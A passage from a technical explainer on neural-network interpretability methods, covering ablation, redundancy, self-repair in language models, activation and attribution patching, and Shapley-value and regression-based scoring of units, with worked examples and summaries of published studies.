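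Even a value that a unit often takes can be impossible given the values of the other units in the layer. A and B are equal on every input. Suppose we add a later unit that computes ReLU(B − A) and subtracts ten times the result from F. This unit is never active in normal use, so it doesn't affect F. If we set A to zero at x = 1, the new unit becomes active and F falls by 10. A would get by far the highest score in the layer, even though this effect depends entirely on a path the network never uses. Mean ablation would still give A a score of 5.

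*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but the paper constructs examples in which an intervention activates a hidden pathway and still produces the behaviour the researcher expected. Such cases are hard to detect because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

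### The dispute over class-selective units

In 2018, ablation experiments started a dispute about image networks. Many studies had described units that respond mainly to one class of image, and it seemed natural to assume that these were the important ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A filter that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that fires only on cats scores 1.

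Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They also found no sign that selective filters mattered more in a larger network trained on ImageNet. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximisation, may be misleading.

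Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring accuracy on each class separately. They studied a version of the image network AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing that filter alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points.

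The overall figure hides these losses because it is the average of the class figures. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Averaging also removes the difference that selectivity ought to predict. If switching off one filter lowers a single class by 10 points and switching off another lowers each of ten classes by 1 point, the overall figure falls by the same amount, though only the first filter is specialised.

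When Zhou and colleagues measured overall accuracy, they confirmed the earlier finding that switching off less selective filters does more damage. The relationship reversed when they measured the damage to the worst-hit class instead. The two studies therefore agree about overall performance, and most of their disagreement comes from how they defined importance.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat. With 200 test images per class, even a removal that changed a few answers at random would probably lower accuracy on some class by several points. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random mixtures of filters, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single filters did, so chance cannot explain the whole effect.

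Training methods may explain some of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, removing single filters did less damage to particular classes. The filters Morcos and colleagues studied may therefore have been less specialised.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested how few filters a class depends on. They used VGG-16, another network trained on the 365 kinds of place, and removed the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer one at a time. For each class, they ranked the filters by how much removing each one hurt the network's performance on that class in training images. They then removed sets of filters and tested the network on new images. The table shows the results for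 ski resorts.

| Filters removed | Telling ski resorts from other places (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four filters lowered accuracy on the ski-resort class to 64.0%. The other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's top 20 filters reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, close to guessing. This is strong evidence that a small set of filters can be nearly essential for recognizing one class while barely affecting overall accuracy.

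The top four filters for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees under the overlap measure from Network Dissection. But Bau and colleagues chose the filters by how much damage removing them caused and looked up the concepts afterwards, so this does not show that the best snow detector must matter for ski resorts. They tested whether filters chosen for matching a concept affect the output on a different network, which generates pictures of churches. They ranked its filters by how well they matched trees and removed the top 20. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, while buildings and other objects stayed as they were. Almost half the tree area remained, so other filters must also help to produce trees.

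Ablating units in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. The network learned its weights with those units present, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out, and it might have solved the task another way without them. Researchers have therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training data.

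### Redundancy

According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), another group confirmed that selective units matter little when removed one at a time, but found signs that they help when many units are removed in succession. This could happen if several units do the same job, as A and B do in the four-unit network. The table shows the effect of setting units to zero at x = 1.

| Removed | F | Effect |
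|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | – |
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | −0.5 | 1 |

Removing either A or B alone doesn't change F, but removing both lowers it by 1. A's effect is therefore 0 when B is present and 1 when B is missing, and both figures are correct.

An ablation score measures the effect of one particular removal, with one particular replacement, while the rest of the network stays in place. It does not measure how much A contributes to the normal calculation, in which A supplies half of the capped sum. A and C both score zero, although the output depends on A and B together and not on C at all. A low score therefore cannot distinguish a unit with a backup from a unit that does nothing. A high score is more informative because it shows that the network's output depends on the unit's activation, provided the replacement itself did not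 cause the damage.

Trained networks contain both kinds of low-scoring unit. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered to most classes, some that mattered only to particular classes and some that did not matter at all. It also found features that several units represented redundantly.

Some training methods encourage redundancy. *Dropout* switches off a random fraction of units at every training step, so the network has to work without them. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, then removed units from each. Each network kept almost all its accuracy on the training images until the fraction of units removed was about the same as its dropout fraction. Past that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels. They suggest that a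 memorising network can store just enough copies of its information to withstand dropout. Switching off single units in such a network would make each copy look unimportant.

One remedy is to remove several units at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs, and removing two units is not enough if three do the same job.

### Self-repair in language models

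Switching off A in the four-unit network does not change B's activation. In a language model, however, later layers read the altered residual stream and change their own outputs. These changes often partly restore the original answer, an effect called *self-repair*.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct and total effects. The *direct effect* is the layer's direct logit attribution score for the model's preferred word. The *total effect* is how much that word's logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and the later layers respond.

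For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also harm any later layers that rely on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred word, also lowered it less after the removal. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout cannot be the cause, because this model's training did not use it.

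Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers measured self-repair for every head of Pythia-1B, an open model, over a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Many heads in the later layers had some self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the logit rose when they removed a head that had been adding to it. Therefore, no fixed correction, such as dividing every ablation score by the same number, could recover the direct effects.

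Part of the repair comes from the last normalisation step, without any later head or neuron being involved. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so this step divides the stream by a smaller number and everything left in it counts for slightly more. If the correct word's logit is 15 and the smaller divisor makes the remaining numbers grow by 2%, the logit gains 0.3, which would offset most of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough guide. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most, or holding the divisor fixed during the experiment.

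Another part of self-repair comes from later neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. But the head's net contribution in the intact model was only 0.3, so calling the difference a repair is misleading. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a noticeable share of a head's direct effect, but in Pythia-160M the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

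*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes this explanation further, arguing that compensation in general is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. It tests the idea on four instruction-tuned models and a circuit in GPT-2 small. There is independent evidence that such opposition is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined seven families of open models and found that in five of them, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even without any ablation.

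When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes did more than stop opposing it and added something similar in its place. They warn that such extreme changes create states that do not occur in ordinary use, and that the replacement may come from a separate mechanism. GPT-2 was one of the two model families in which neighbouring layers did not show this opposition, yet GPT-2 models also repair themselves, so the opposition cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

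*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured the parts of this repair separately in GPT-2 XL. With ten attention heads set to zero, the model's preference for the right answer was 0.97 logits higher than the loss of the heads' direct contributions predicted. Other components contributing more to the answer accounted for 0.51 of this. The remaining 0.46 was the combined effect of normalisation and of weaker suppression by heads known to suppress words the model is already predicting. The 0.51 may also include reduced opposition to the answer, since a neuron that subtracts less counts as contributing more. Repair also occurred when the heads ran at lower numerical precision, so it does not depend on deleting them.

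Self-repair depends on more than the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing blocks of an image model with random disturbances of the same size, and found that the compensation depended on what the removed block had been computing. Self-repair also does not protect every part of a model. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, the damage from removing an early layer typically lasts to the end of the network.

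Rushing and Nanda consider partial repair a manageable problem for researchers who only want to find the important heads. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. Heads near the cut-off are easier to misclassify, because two heads with equal direct effects can fall on opposite sides of it if the model compensates for one more than the other. McGrath and colleagues raise the harder question of whether responsibility for an answer belongs to the layer that produced it in the intact model or to the layers that would have produced it if that layer were switched off.

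## Swapping activations between inputs and estimating the effect from gradients

*Patching*, also called an interchange intervention, starts with two ordinary runs of a network on different inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. The inputs usually differ in a single respect, so the effect on the output shows which units carry that difference. Ablation, by contrast, compares the network with a damaged copy of itself.

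### One pair of sentences

A language model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". To find the units that tell it whether the subject is plural, we can use the output

F = logit of "are" − logit of "is"

and proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The parents" and save every activation. Suppose F is 4.
2. Run it on "The parent" and save every activation again. Suppose F is −2.
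3. Run it on "The parents" once more, but overwrite one unit's activation with the value saved from "The parent". The later layers recalculate their activations from the new value.
4. Record the change in F. If F falls from 4 to 2.5, the unit's effect is 1.5, a quarter of the 6 that separates the two sentences.

Ablation would also remove whatever the unit does for both sentences. For example, setting one of a language model's massive activations to zero could do great damage, but patching would give that activation a score near zero because its value is almost the same in both sentences. Resample ablation also uses a real activation, but takes it from a randomly chosen input that may differ in topic and grammar as well as number, so the measured effect mixes all of these.

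Patching cannot detect a unit that does the same job in both sentences, even if the model would fail without it. For example, patching with the pair above can't show which units lead the model to predict that a verb comes next.

Patching can also produce an unnatural combination of activations, because the copied value comes from a real run but now sits among activations from a different sentence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the two may be incompatible. The extra unit in the last section that computed ReLU(B − A) would respond to a patched A just as it does to an ablated one.

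### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used patching to study gender bias. Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. In the paper's example, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. The analysis measures how much of the drug's effect on recovery goes through the aspirin, which is called the *mediator*. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron as the mediator between a sentence and the model's prediction.

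They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and calculated the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For this prompt the ratio was 3.1%/22.4%, or about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", it rose to 31.5%/2.4%, or about 13.1. They then defined three effects, each as a proportional change from the original ratio:

- The *total effect* is the change when "man" replaces "nurse". Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
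- The *indirect effect* is the change when the sentence still says "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it has for "man".
- The *direct effect* is the change when the sentence says "man" but the neuron keeps the value it has for "nurse".

The last two are patches in opposite directions. In a medical trial, analysts need assumptions to estimate these effects because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Researchers can measure the effects directly in a network because they can run it on the same sentence under any intervention.

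Across 2,873 prompts about professions, the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3. With random weights it was 0.12, so the bias came from training. Vig and colleagues then simultaneously patched the neurons with the largest indirect effects. Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of that 4% were in the word embeddings (the numbers that first represent each word) and the first layer. Many of the other 96% reduced the effect.

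The experiment's design may explain part of this concentration in early layers. A "neuron" here is one number in a layer's representation of a word, and the experiment patched neurons only at the profession word. The model makes its prediction at the end of the prompt, so a neuron in a late layer at the profession word has few remaining layers through which to affect the prediction.

To study attention heads, they used a different set of sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and patched each head's attention weights. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them.

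Vig and colleagues also concluded that neurons work together, because the separate indirect effects in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all the neurons together. For heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. But the ratio they used can produce such a gap even if the neurons don't interact. The ratio equals e raised to the difference between the two logits, so adding to the logit difference multiplies the ratio. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.0473 to the logit difference, whatever the others do. Together they multiply the ratio by about 113, an effect of 112. Each one alone has an effect of 0.048, for a sum of only 4.8.

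The heads would show little of this gap because the total effect on their sentences was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and for such small changes the ratio is almost proportional to the logit difference. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures, so the ratio may not fully explain the gap. Still, the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 is weak evidence that the neurons interact. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects add up in logits, which is partly why they recommend the logit difference.

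### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching from "The parent" into "The parents" can give a different result from patching the other way. The four-unit network, with output F = min(A + B, 1) − 0.5D, shows why. We run it on x = 1, where F is 0.5, and on the baseline x = 0, where F and every activation are zero. Both columns below show how much higher F is when the unit has its x = 1 value than when it has its baseline value.

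| Unit | Baseline value copied into the x = 1 run | x = 1 value copied into the baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the x = 1 run, A appears to have no effect because B backs it up. In the baseline run, A alone raises the sum from 0 to 1, so it appears to account for the entire effect.

The first column tests *necessity*, which is whether the output requires this unit's activation when all the other units are working. The second tests *sufficiency*, which is whether this activation is enough to change the output when everything else stays at the baseline. A is sufficient to raise the capped sum but not necessary to keep it there. Researchers call the first kind of patch *noising* and the second *denoising*, because the first disrupts a run that shows the behaviour and the second is meant to restore the behaviour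 in a run that lacks it.

The pattern reverses when the output needs two units at once. If the output is min(P, Q) and both activations rise from 0 to 1, noising either unit lowers the output by 1, but denoising either one alone leaves it unchanged. Running only one kind of patch can therefore miss backups or units that work only in combination.

Averaging the two columns gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which add up to the change in F and match the conductances, but this does not hold in general. With three redundant units instead of two, noising would give each unit 0 and denoising would give each 1, so the averages would add up to 1.5 although the capped sum rises by only 1.

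The two directions also determine whether direct and indirect effects add up to the total. If we measure the effects as differences in F,

direct effect = total effect − noising effect

because the direct effect is what remains of the change when the unit stays at its baseline value. The indirect effect is the denoising effect. Their sum therefore equals the total only when noising and denoising give the same answer. For D, the direct effect is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 and the indirect effect is −0.5, which add up to the correct 0.5. For A, they are 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5.

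Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of GPT-2 small's top heads approximately added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. The argument above implies that patching these heads had similar effects in both directions, at least on average, so the heads probably did not compensate for each other much on these sentences.

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, if denoising a set of units restores the behaviour, the set forms a cross-section of the *circuit*, the part of the model that produces the behaviour. Other parts of the circuit may lie before or after it. They also say that if noising a set disrupts the behaviour, the set is part of the circuit, though perhaps not all of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation and patching unrelated activations as a control.

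### Attribution patching

Patching every unit takes one forward pass per unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, because each neuron has a separate activation at every token. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching them all would take a month for one pair of prompts.

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. Let a be a unit's activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ its activation in the other run. If the output changed at a constant rate as the activation moved from a to a′, then

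F(a′) ≈ F(a) + (a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a

and the effect of the patch would be

F(a) − F(a′) ≈ (a − a′) × ∂F/∂a

The estimate is the difference between the two activations multiplied by the gradient. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every unit, and one backward pass gives every gradient. If the unit in the example has activation 0.8 for "The parents" and 0.1 for "The parent", and its gradient is 2, the estimate is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, close to the measured 1.5. For a head, which produces several numbers, we add up the products.

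Setting a′ to zero gives gradient × activation, so the second run replaces zero as the baseline. The gradient must come from the run that receives the patch. In the four-unit network, the gradients at x = 1 are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, which give exactly the noising column of the table. The gradients at the baseline are 1, 1, 0 and −0.5, which give the denoising column.

That agreement is partly luck, since saturation can distort these estimates too. At x = 0.6, A's gradient is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect, but setting A to zero lowers F by 0.4.

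### Repairing the estimate

Kramár and colleagues treat attribution patching as a first filter. They rank the units by estimated effect, then actually patch the top ones, which exposes any overestimates among them. Large underestimates are a more serious problem because those units would never be checked. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these underestimates and modified the method to reduce them. They call the new version AtP\*.

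**Saturated attention.** An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the current word, with a *key* computed at each word it can attend to. A softmax turns the resulting scores into shares of attention. When one word already has nearly all the attention, small changes to the scores barely change the shares.

Suppose a word's score gives it 99.3% of the attention, and patching its key lowers the score by 10. Its share drops to 0.7%, a fall of 98.7 percentage points. The slope at the starting point is 0.66 percentage points per unit of score, so the attribution patching estimate is a fall of 6.6 points.

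Kramár and colleagues calculate the new attention shares exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the exact calculation greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that the method missed on a pair of prompts about cities and countries.

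Gradient estimates can miss a unit whose effects partly cancel. Suppose a unit directly changes the output by 1.0 but also changes later layers, which shift the output by −0.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the later layers' contribution is −1.0, an error of about 11%, the estimated total is zero.

GradDrop, the second repair, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the unit's own layer. Suppose the model has 20 layers and the opposing response passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, while blocking any other gives zero, so the corrected average is 1/19, or about 0.05. This is only half the true effect, but the unit may now pass the filter.

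To check this explanation, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. In the first two cases, other effects must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its low score needs another explanation, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

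They compared the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting how many forward passes each needed to find and confirm the units with the largest true effects. Attribution patching clearly beat the alternatives, which included patching random groups of units and inferring from the results which units mattered. AtP\* improved on it, although the missed units it recovered were a small minority. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated sentences, so it does not seem to need carefully matched prompts.

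GradDrop is most useful for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons scored over many pairs. They average the absolute values of the estimates so that opposite effects on different prompts do not cancel.

These results mainly support using the scores to rank units. Kramár and colleagues did not test how closely the estimates match the size of the true effects, and they expected the method to do worse on whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change. AtP\* also did noticeably worse at predicting denoising than noising on a set of prompts about people's names, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Since no repair guarantees finding every important unit, they also patched random groups of the low-ranked units to put a statistical limit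 on how large a missed effect could be.

Two later papers try to correct the size of the estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) divides the error into a large part that depends on the output's curvature and a smaller remainder. For one unit, the corrected formula is

F(a′) ≈ F(a) + (a′ − a) × slope + ½ × (a′ − a)² × curvature

A Hessian-vector product gives the curvature term in one extra calculation, without computing every second derivative. The paper also uses this term to flag unreliable scores, so that researchers can correct only those. In the saturated-attention example, adding the term raises the predicted fall from 6.6 to about 39 percentage points. This is still well short of 98.7, so the remainder is not always small. The correction would not help the capped sum at x = 0.6, since its curvature is zero everywhere except at the corner.

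*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the method's error on the test prompts. Patching those four, rather than estimating their effects, would therefore remove most of the error, provided researchers can identify them in advance.

### Finding neurons for particular tasks

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that support knowledge of different cultures. They used gradient × activation, the version with a zero baseline. This version has no second prompt to cancel contributions that have little to do with culture, such as those from recognising the answer format. They therefore calculated the scores again without the question, keeping only the answer choices and instructions, and subtracted these scores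 from the originals. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on simple reading questions whose answers were country names.

The remaining neurons made up less than 1% of the total. Suppressing them lowered performance on tests of cultural knowledge by up to 30% but left performance on general language tests largely unchanged. This is good evidence that the neurons matter more for cultural questions than for general language tasks.

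*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used attribution patching to test whether language models use different neurons for different kinds of thinking. The study covered 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task had pairs of equal-length prompts with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table" (are) and "The key on the table" (is). To score highly on this pair, a neuron must respond differently to "keys" and "key", and the model's choice between "are" and "is" must be sensitive to the neuron's activation.

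For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set) averaged 12.9% for tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

They tested the neurons by intervention, since the scores are only estimates. They took the top neurons for one task and patched them while the model worked on another. For example, while the model read an addition problem, they might give the neurons selected for a different arithmetic task the activations those neurons would have on a slightly altered version of the addition problem. They did not patch a task's own top neurons during that task, because this was almost certain to have some effect. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

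| Neurons selected for | Fall in accuracy, other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy, tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The contrast strongly supports the claim that the selected neurons matter mainly for one kind of task. Tasks of other kinds serve as a control, and the same patching procedure did little harm on them. The result for social reasoning is much weaker, with a fall of only 7.9% even on similar tasks.

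Tasks of the same kind can also share features unrelated to reasoning. Seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks, for example, used the same prompt layout with two worked examples. Han and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, and found that its neurons separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. If the prompts' wording or layout had produced the whole pattern, it should have appeared in GPT-2 too.

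Their two descriptions of the score conflict. In one, the alternative activation replaces a neuron's original activation (noising), which tests necessity. In the other, the original activation is restored in the alternative run, which tests sufficiency. The choice affects which neurons are selected, because noising gives low scores to neurons that have backups. The intervention noised more than a thousand neurons at once, so it shows that the models rely on the selected set, but not that each neuron's score is accurate.

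## Scoring units in groups

Han and colleagues patched a thousand neurons together, which doesn't show how much each one contributes. Scoring units one at a time doesn't show their combined effect either. In the four-unit network, with output F = min(A + B, 1) − 0.5D, removing only A or only B at x = 1 leaves F unchanged, but removing both lowers F by 1.

A complete account would list the output for every subset of units. A set of n units has 2ⁿ subsets, so the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³, far too many to measure. Researchers therefore sample the subsets or search among them and turn the results into one number per unit.

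### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a network, we treat the units as the players. The value v(S) of a group S is the output when the units in S keep their activations and all the others are at their baseline. The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (number of groups of the same size as S)

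where the sum and the count both cover only groups without i. In other words, we average the change that i makes to groups of each size, then average over the sizes. For A at x = 1, the calculation is:

| Size of the group A joins | Groups where A adds 1 | Groups where A adds 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty group | – | 1 |
| 1 | {C}, {D} | {B} | 2/3 |
| 2 | {C, D} | {B, C}, {B, D} | 1/3 |
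| 3 | – | {B, C, D} | 0 |

The four averages have a mean of 0.5, so that is A's score. B also gets 0.5, C gets 0 and D gets −0.5.

We get the same scores by switching the units on one at a time and averaging each unit's effect on the output over all possible orders. This average is the unit's Shapley value. A adds 1 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so its score is 1/2. In any order, the changes add up to the full output minus the output at the baseline, so the scores are complete. In this example, they also equal the conductances and the average of the noising and denoising effects. With three redundant units, the averages of the noising and denoising effects add up to more than the total change in output, while the Shapley value gives each unit 1/3.

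*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) justifies the Shapley value by its properties. A unit that doesn't change the value of any group it joins scores zero. Two units that are interchangeable in every group get the same score. If we add two performance measures together, a unit's score on the combined measure is the sum of its scores on the two. The Shapley value is the only complete scoring rule with all three properties.

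These properties don't determine which units count as players. Suppose unit P affects the output only through unit Q in the next layer, and the output is 1 with both present and 0 otherwise. If only P's layer is included in the game, P scores 1. If both layers are included, P and Q score 0.5 each. Including both layers avoids counting the same effect twice, so their scores can be added, but a unit's score then depends on which other layers the researcher included.

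**Neuron Shapley.** Ghorbani and Zou scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image network, by their contribution to its accuracy. They removed the filters one at a time in a random order, replacing each one's output with its mean and recording the drop in accuracy. The average drop from removing a filter, taken over many random orders, estimates its Shapley value.

Two shortcuts made this feasible. The first stopped each run when accuracy fell below a threshold and recorded zero for the remaining filters, because removing about 10% of the filters at random already ruins the network. The second kept a confidence interval for each score and continued sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. On a smaller network, this second shortcut needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling. Scoring Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines, compared with 19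 hours for conductance.

Removing the ten filters with the highest scores lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to near chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. This is strong evidence that the network needs a few particular filters, but not that those filters do most of the computation, since the network also fails when a random tenth of its filters is removed.

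Ghorbani and Zou had to remove about twice as many filters to lower accuracy by a similar amount when they chose the filters by conductance rather than Neuron Shapley. The test favours Neuron Shapley because both measure how accuracy changes when filters are fixed at their means. But the gap was also large for a single class when both methods had the same 25 images available. Removing 20 filters lowered accuracy on carousels to 8% with filters chosen by Neuron Shapley and to 40% with filters chosen by conductance.

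The network's early collapse also lowers the scores of redundant filters relative to others. Suppose that removing a filter without a backup lowers accuracy by a fixed amount while the network still works, which is only during the first tenth of removals. The filter has a 10% chance of being in the first tenth of a random order, so it scores 10% of that amount. If a filter has one backup, removing it lowers accuracy only when the backup is already gone and the network still works, which happens in 0.5% of orders. Each filter in the pair therefore scores a twentieth as much as the filter without a backup, even though removing both would lower accuracy by the same amount. This is a property of the Shapley value in a fragile network, so more sampling would not change it.

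Negative scores are also useful because they identify filters that reduce accuracy. In a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a set of images balanced by gender and skin colour. This raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9% on images they had not used for scoring.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the 704 attention heads of the language model TinyLlama on 500 grade-school mathematics problems. Most of the highest-scoring heads are in layers 8 to 16 of 22. The estimate uses a pairwise approximation, which can cause errors because it leaves out the joint effects of larger groups. Suppose three units are redundant, so that any one of them alone produces the full score of 1. The pairwise calculation starts with 1 for each unit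 and subtracts half of its overlap with each of the other two, which gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The correct Shapley value is 1/3.

### Regression on random removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, start from a practical goal: predicting what will happen when someone removes a group of units. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), removes a random set of units, records the output, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits the formula

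output ≈ b + sum of wᵢ over the units still present

by choosing the constant b and the coefficients wᵢ that make the squared errors as small as possible. The coefficient wᵢ is unit i's score.

COAR was tested on three image networks, with units removed by setting their weights to zero. The output was the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

| Network | Units scored | Share removed each time | Random sets |
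|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues then removed new random sets of filters and compared the regression's predictions with the actual outputs. On ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.65, against 0.34 when they added up the effects of removing each filter alone. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, which was about 42% for the regression and 12% for the single removals. On ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.74 for sets of the size used in fitting and fell only to 0.68 when they removed 15% of the filters. Conductance and internal influence predicted the outputs poorly on all three networks.

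This is clearly better than single removals, and surprisingly good for a formula that only adds up fixed effects. But more than half of the variation on ResNet-50 remained unexplained, either because filters interact or because estimating so many coefficients introduced errors.

Suppose we remove each unit in the four-unit network with probability q, independently of the others. Unit A's presence affects the output only when unit B is missing, which happens with probability q, so A's coefficient is q.

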